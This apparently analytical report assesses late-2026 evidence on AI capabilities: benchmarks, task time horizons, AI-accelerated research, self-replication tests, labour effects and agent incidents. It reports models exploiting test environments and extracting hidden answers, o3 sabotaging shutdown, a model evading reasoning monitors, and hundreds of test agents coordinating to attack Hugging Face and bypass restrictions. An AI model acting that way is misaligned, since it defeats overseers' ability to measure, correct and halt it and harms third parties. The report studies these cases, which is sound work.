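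On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9%. The foundation had tested it with two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a task. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies because it comes from the Standard harness, which every model gets. The higher score is a better guide to what machines can do, since a company selling an agent will give it the best memory available.

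A harness can also make a model look more general than it is. The Decoder describes tests in which Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on a game it had not seen. The people who built the harness had already done much of the reasoning for the familiar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists unverified scores, submitted by developers, that range from 5.2% to 63.1% on the public games, where anyone can tune a system to the test.

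AI has improved almost as fast at mathematics. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the set too easy to be useful. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the benchmark in June after finding errors in 42% of its problems, but the corrections cannot account for such a large rise. However, the problems all have definite answers, and people had already decided they were worth solving.

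Agents do worse at everyday errands, which have neither advantage. In November 2026 a group including researchers from Berkeley and Hugging Face published ShellBench, which gives agents multi-step personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and attempted fraud. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra came top but succeeded in all three identical runs for fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. The harness again changed the results. One of Meta's models scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, and GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the first but trailed it in the second.

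A single model can now learn unfamiliar games, do research mathematics and handle a fair amount of office work, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. The newer model is also erratic, which would matter a great deal if it were running a government ministry.

### Long work without help

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of how much a model can do alone. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. For each model they fitted a curve, which in simplified form is:

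chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. The horizon therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through those two points would put the horizon at about seven minutes for 90% success and about seven seconds for 99%. The curve shouldn't be trusted that far, but it supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic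 over AI progress* that the 50% standard measures ability without measuring reliability. This objection is decisive for a payroll clerk's work. It matters less where results are easy to check and the model can try again, and least for an attacker, who may need to succeed only once.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are unreliable even at a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Testers need tasks that a model fails in order to locate its limit, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of their hardest tasks. METR has warned against trusting estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks.

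Some models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, so METR could not give a firm number.

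In November METR published a harder set of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by late 2027.

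The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, recalculates METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon measured at 40 hours might really be 17 or 92.

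The main dispute is whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that computers score the tasks automatically, the tasks involve no colleagues or rivals, and few of them penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR used times from a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. That goes too far, since a model that could not do tidy tasks would hardly manage untidy ones, but the benchmark is clearly biased toward overstating what models can do in ordinary work.

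Data from inside the companies give some idea of how far agents' performance on real work falls short of their benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore had about even odds of completing a task of two or three hours, whereas on METR's tasks the equivalent length was about a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80% success and finds that agents meet it on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

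Part of the gap arises because METR based its times on skilled people who were new to the task. Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 40-hour week of work would take four hours, which is not far from OpenAI's experience at 50%. The same adjustment does not close the gap at 80%, which Naam puts at more than thirtyfold. OpenAI's figures may also be biased, since its staff could be handing over harder jobs as the agents improve.

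A machine trying to run institutions would need to keep succeeding for months. Suppose a plan has four week-long stages and the machine has a 50% chance of completing each one. If a single failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). A machine that could detect a failure and restart the stage would do far better, so the ability to recognise mistakes may matter more than the length of task the machine can complete.

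### Building successors

Measurements of recursive self-improvement come mostly from the AI companies themselves. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Leading a quarter of the work also might not speed up research much, because that quarter could be the easy part.

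The pace of AI research is closer to the subject of Good's argument. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

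Anthropic's public statement no longer held by the end of autumn. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company with access to internal data and staff. They concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. The main evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

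That result depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

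Outsiders cannot check this, because most of the best evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a respectable reason, and it also suits a company with commercial secrets. METR took no payment, but it depends on Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

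The cause of the speed-up matters more than its exact size. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If both the doubling and the 80% are right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but their analysis does not settle AI's share. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without training larger models, but they can't both be right about the main cause.

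In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The company as a whole would gain much less, because faster coding doesn't shorten the other parts of research. If a researcher spends half her time coding and half waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times faster cuts a ten-hour job to about 5.4 hours, which makes her less than twice as fast.

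OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but 25% of attempts at writing the code that serves models to users. Choosing what to build still seems to be mostly human work. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's specialists mostly named people when asked who had the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one said it had made important suggestions.

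METR's November tests gave a similar result. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In July, a team led by Kirgis had run a similar test with research papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the code ran, so the failure was again one of judgment.

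An experiment based on a public contest shows that, until recently, AI models working without human help made only small improvements to AI training. In the contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 per run to beat an already excellent record. The best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, when a 1% gain cost roughly $2,500 of human work. Several stronger models have come out since.

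Company policies already treat this ability as a present concern. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, is its first public model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that as roughly the effect of giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the spring, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

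None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion. If the rate of progress doubles once and stays there, ten years of progress takes five. An explosion needs the rate to keep rising because each generation of AI makes the next one easier to build, which is the premise that Good left unproved. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR was not confident in that conclusion. The first data on Good's premise lean somewhat in his favour, but they cover only one year of benchmark scores from one company.

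### Running without permission

To survive people's attempts to switch it off, a system would need to obtain money and computers, copy its own weights to computers outside its developer's control, start the copy, and keep it running for months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, split self-replication into 20 kinds of task for RepliBench, a test it published in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model then, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of them, and on 9 when the institute used the hardest versions. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about 52% of the time if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Models could rent computers and copy files out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies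 that would last. The institute later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones very probably do better. The tests also took place in controlled environments and scored each step separately. An escaped copy would have to pay its bills while its developer, the police and the cloud companies looked for it. It would also need a lot of hardware, since the most capable models are too large to run on a laptop.

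A machine also has to act on the ability. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and told it to allow any shutdown. The model disobeyed and sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, though only in a test and for a few minutes. It may have been trying to finish the problems, as Omohundro's chess robot would, or it may have been confused by competing instructions.

To get away with sabotage or escape, a model would have to hide what it was doing. Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. No public report describes a model that copied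 itself to outside computers and stayed there against its developer's wishes.

### Doing people's jobs

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI directly tested whether AI agents could replace human workers. They used the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The best agent produced work a client would accept on 2.5% of them. That result is more than a year old, so newer tests are a better guide.

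Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, cover 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, finance and law. The best model completed only 12% of the tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish account, gives more of the results:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
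| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | about $430 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | about $150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | about $560 |

The last column is the cost divided by the success rate. A few hundred dollars for a day of professional work would be a bargain, but the buyer also has to find the one good result among eight or ten, which may take an expert longer than doing the job themselves.

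The scores are low partly because safety filters blocked some work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra comes first. Every model scored zero in law. The tasks came from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so had a reason to find things that models cannot do.

OpenAI has the opposite incentive, and its results for GPT-6.2 Astra look much better. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the model gave correct answers in all five attempts on 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says the model also passed a legal test, in which one invented citation means a zero, at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. Legal work therefore looks impossible or only difficult for these models, depending on who sets the task.

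OpenAI's own staff behave as though agents can do a large part of a job. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. In a survey, the median respondent said their team would give up 40% of its people for three months to keep its coding agents. That choice was hypothetical, but the spending is stronger evidence, since few firms would spend that much on something useless.

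The wider labour market shows much smaller effects. The clearest sign of harm is among beginners. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they saw no widespread displacement. Replacement would probably appear first in junior hiring, because firms can cut it without dismissing anyone, but employers also cut it for other reasons, such as high interest rates.

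Other studies find no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had made essentially no difference to earnings or hours by 2024. The Yale Budget Lab found no unusual change in the mix of American jobs in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. Both studies mostly cover chatbots, which responded only when prompted, and neither can rule out an effect from the agents of 2026.

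A study of programmers by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang helps explain how large gains on tasks can leave employment almost unchanged. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People still had to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. Those steps protect jobs as long as machines are bad at them, and they require the same kinds of judgment on which AI systems did poorly in METR's tests.

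### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents caused a serious incident outside the laboratory while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. The roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a makeshift message board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. METR, which investigated afterwards, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

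There were other cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly. In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

The UK AI Security Institute has since tested this tendency in simulation. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model, did so in 6.3%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyberattack requests.

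On one reading, the July attack was an accident with a badly configured tool. People had told the agents to practise hacking, and a program trained to break into systems will break into any it can reach. The agents were not fully isolated, as LeCun emphasised. They were apparently trying to do well in the test, and nothing published suggests that they tried to preserve themselves or gain lasting power. About 500 of them took no part. Better engineering would have prevented the attack, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it found that they were probably its own.

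The other reading is that it was an early loss of control. OpenAI had not authorised the attack or the message board, and the agents cooperated in a way the company had tried to prevent. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. Control includes the ability to halt a system, and OpenAI could not have decided to halt its agents' attack before it knew they were behind it. The September incident also happened after OpenAI had strengthened its precautions.

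Bad configuration explains how the agents got out, but not what they did next. Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg while badly performing the one task its makers had built it to do. The agents targeted a company unrelated to their assignment because it might hold something that would help them complete it. That is an instrumental goal in Omohundro's sense, and a narrow tool cannot have one. So this was a loss of control, but a local one that lasted days before people reversed it. Disempowerment would require a loss of control that people could not reverse, and a system that cannot run without its developer's computers is poorly placed to cause one.

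OpenAI responded by expanding its research on safety and alignment. Its documented effort grew by 77% between January and September, and much of that growth came after July.

On the evidence available by the end of November 2026, the five abilities stand as follows.

| Ability | Strongest evidence | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving unfamiliar problems | Up to 99.9% on games without instructions | Erratic on everyday errands | Shown, unevenly |
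| Long work without help | Week-long tasks, about half the time | Far shorter tasks in real research, especially at 80% success | Partly shown |
| Building successors | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI | People still choose most of the ideas; key data are secret | Partly shown |
| Running without permission | Many separate steps of self-replication in tests | No known copy surviving outside its developer's control | Not shown |
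| Doing people's jobs | Many professional tasks; fewer young workers in exposed occupations | Few whole projects; little or no effect on total employment | Partly shown |
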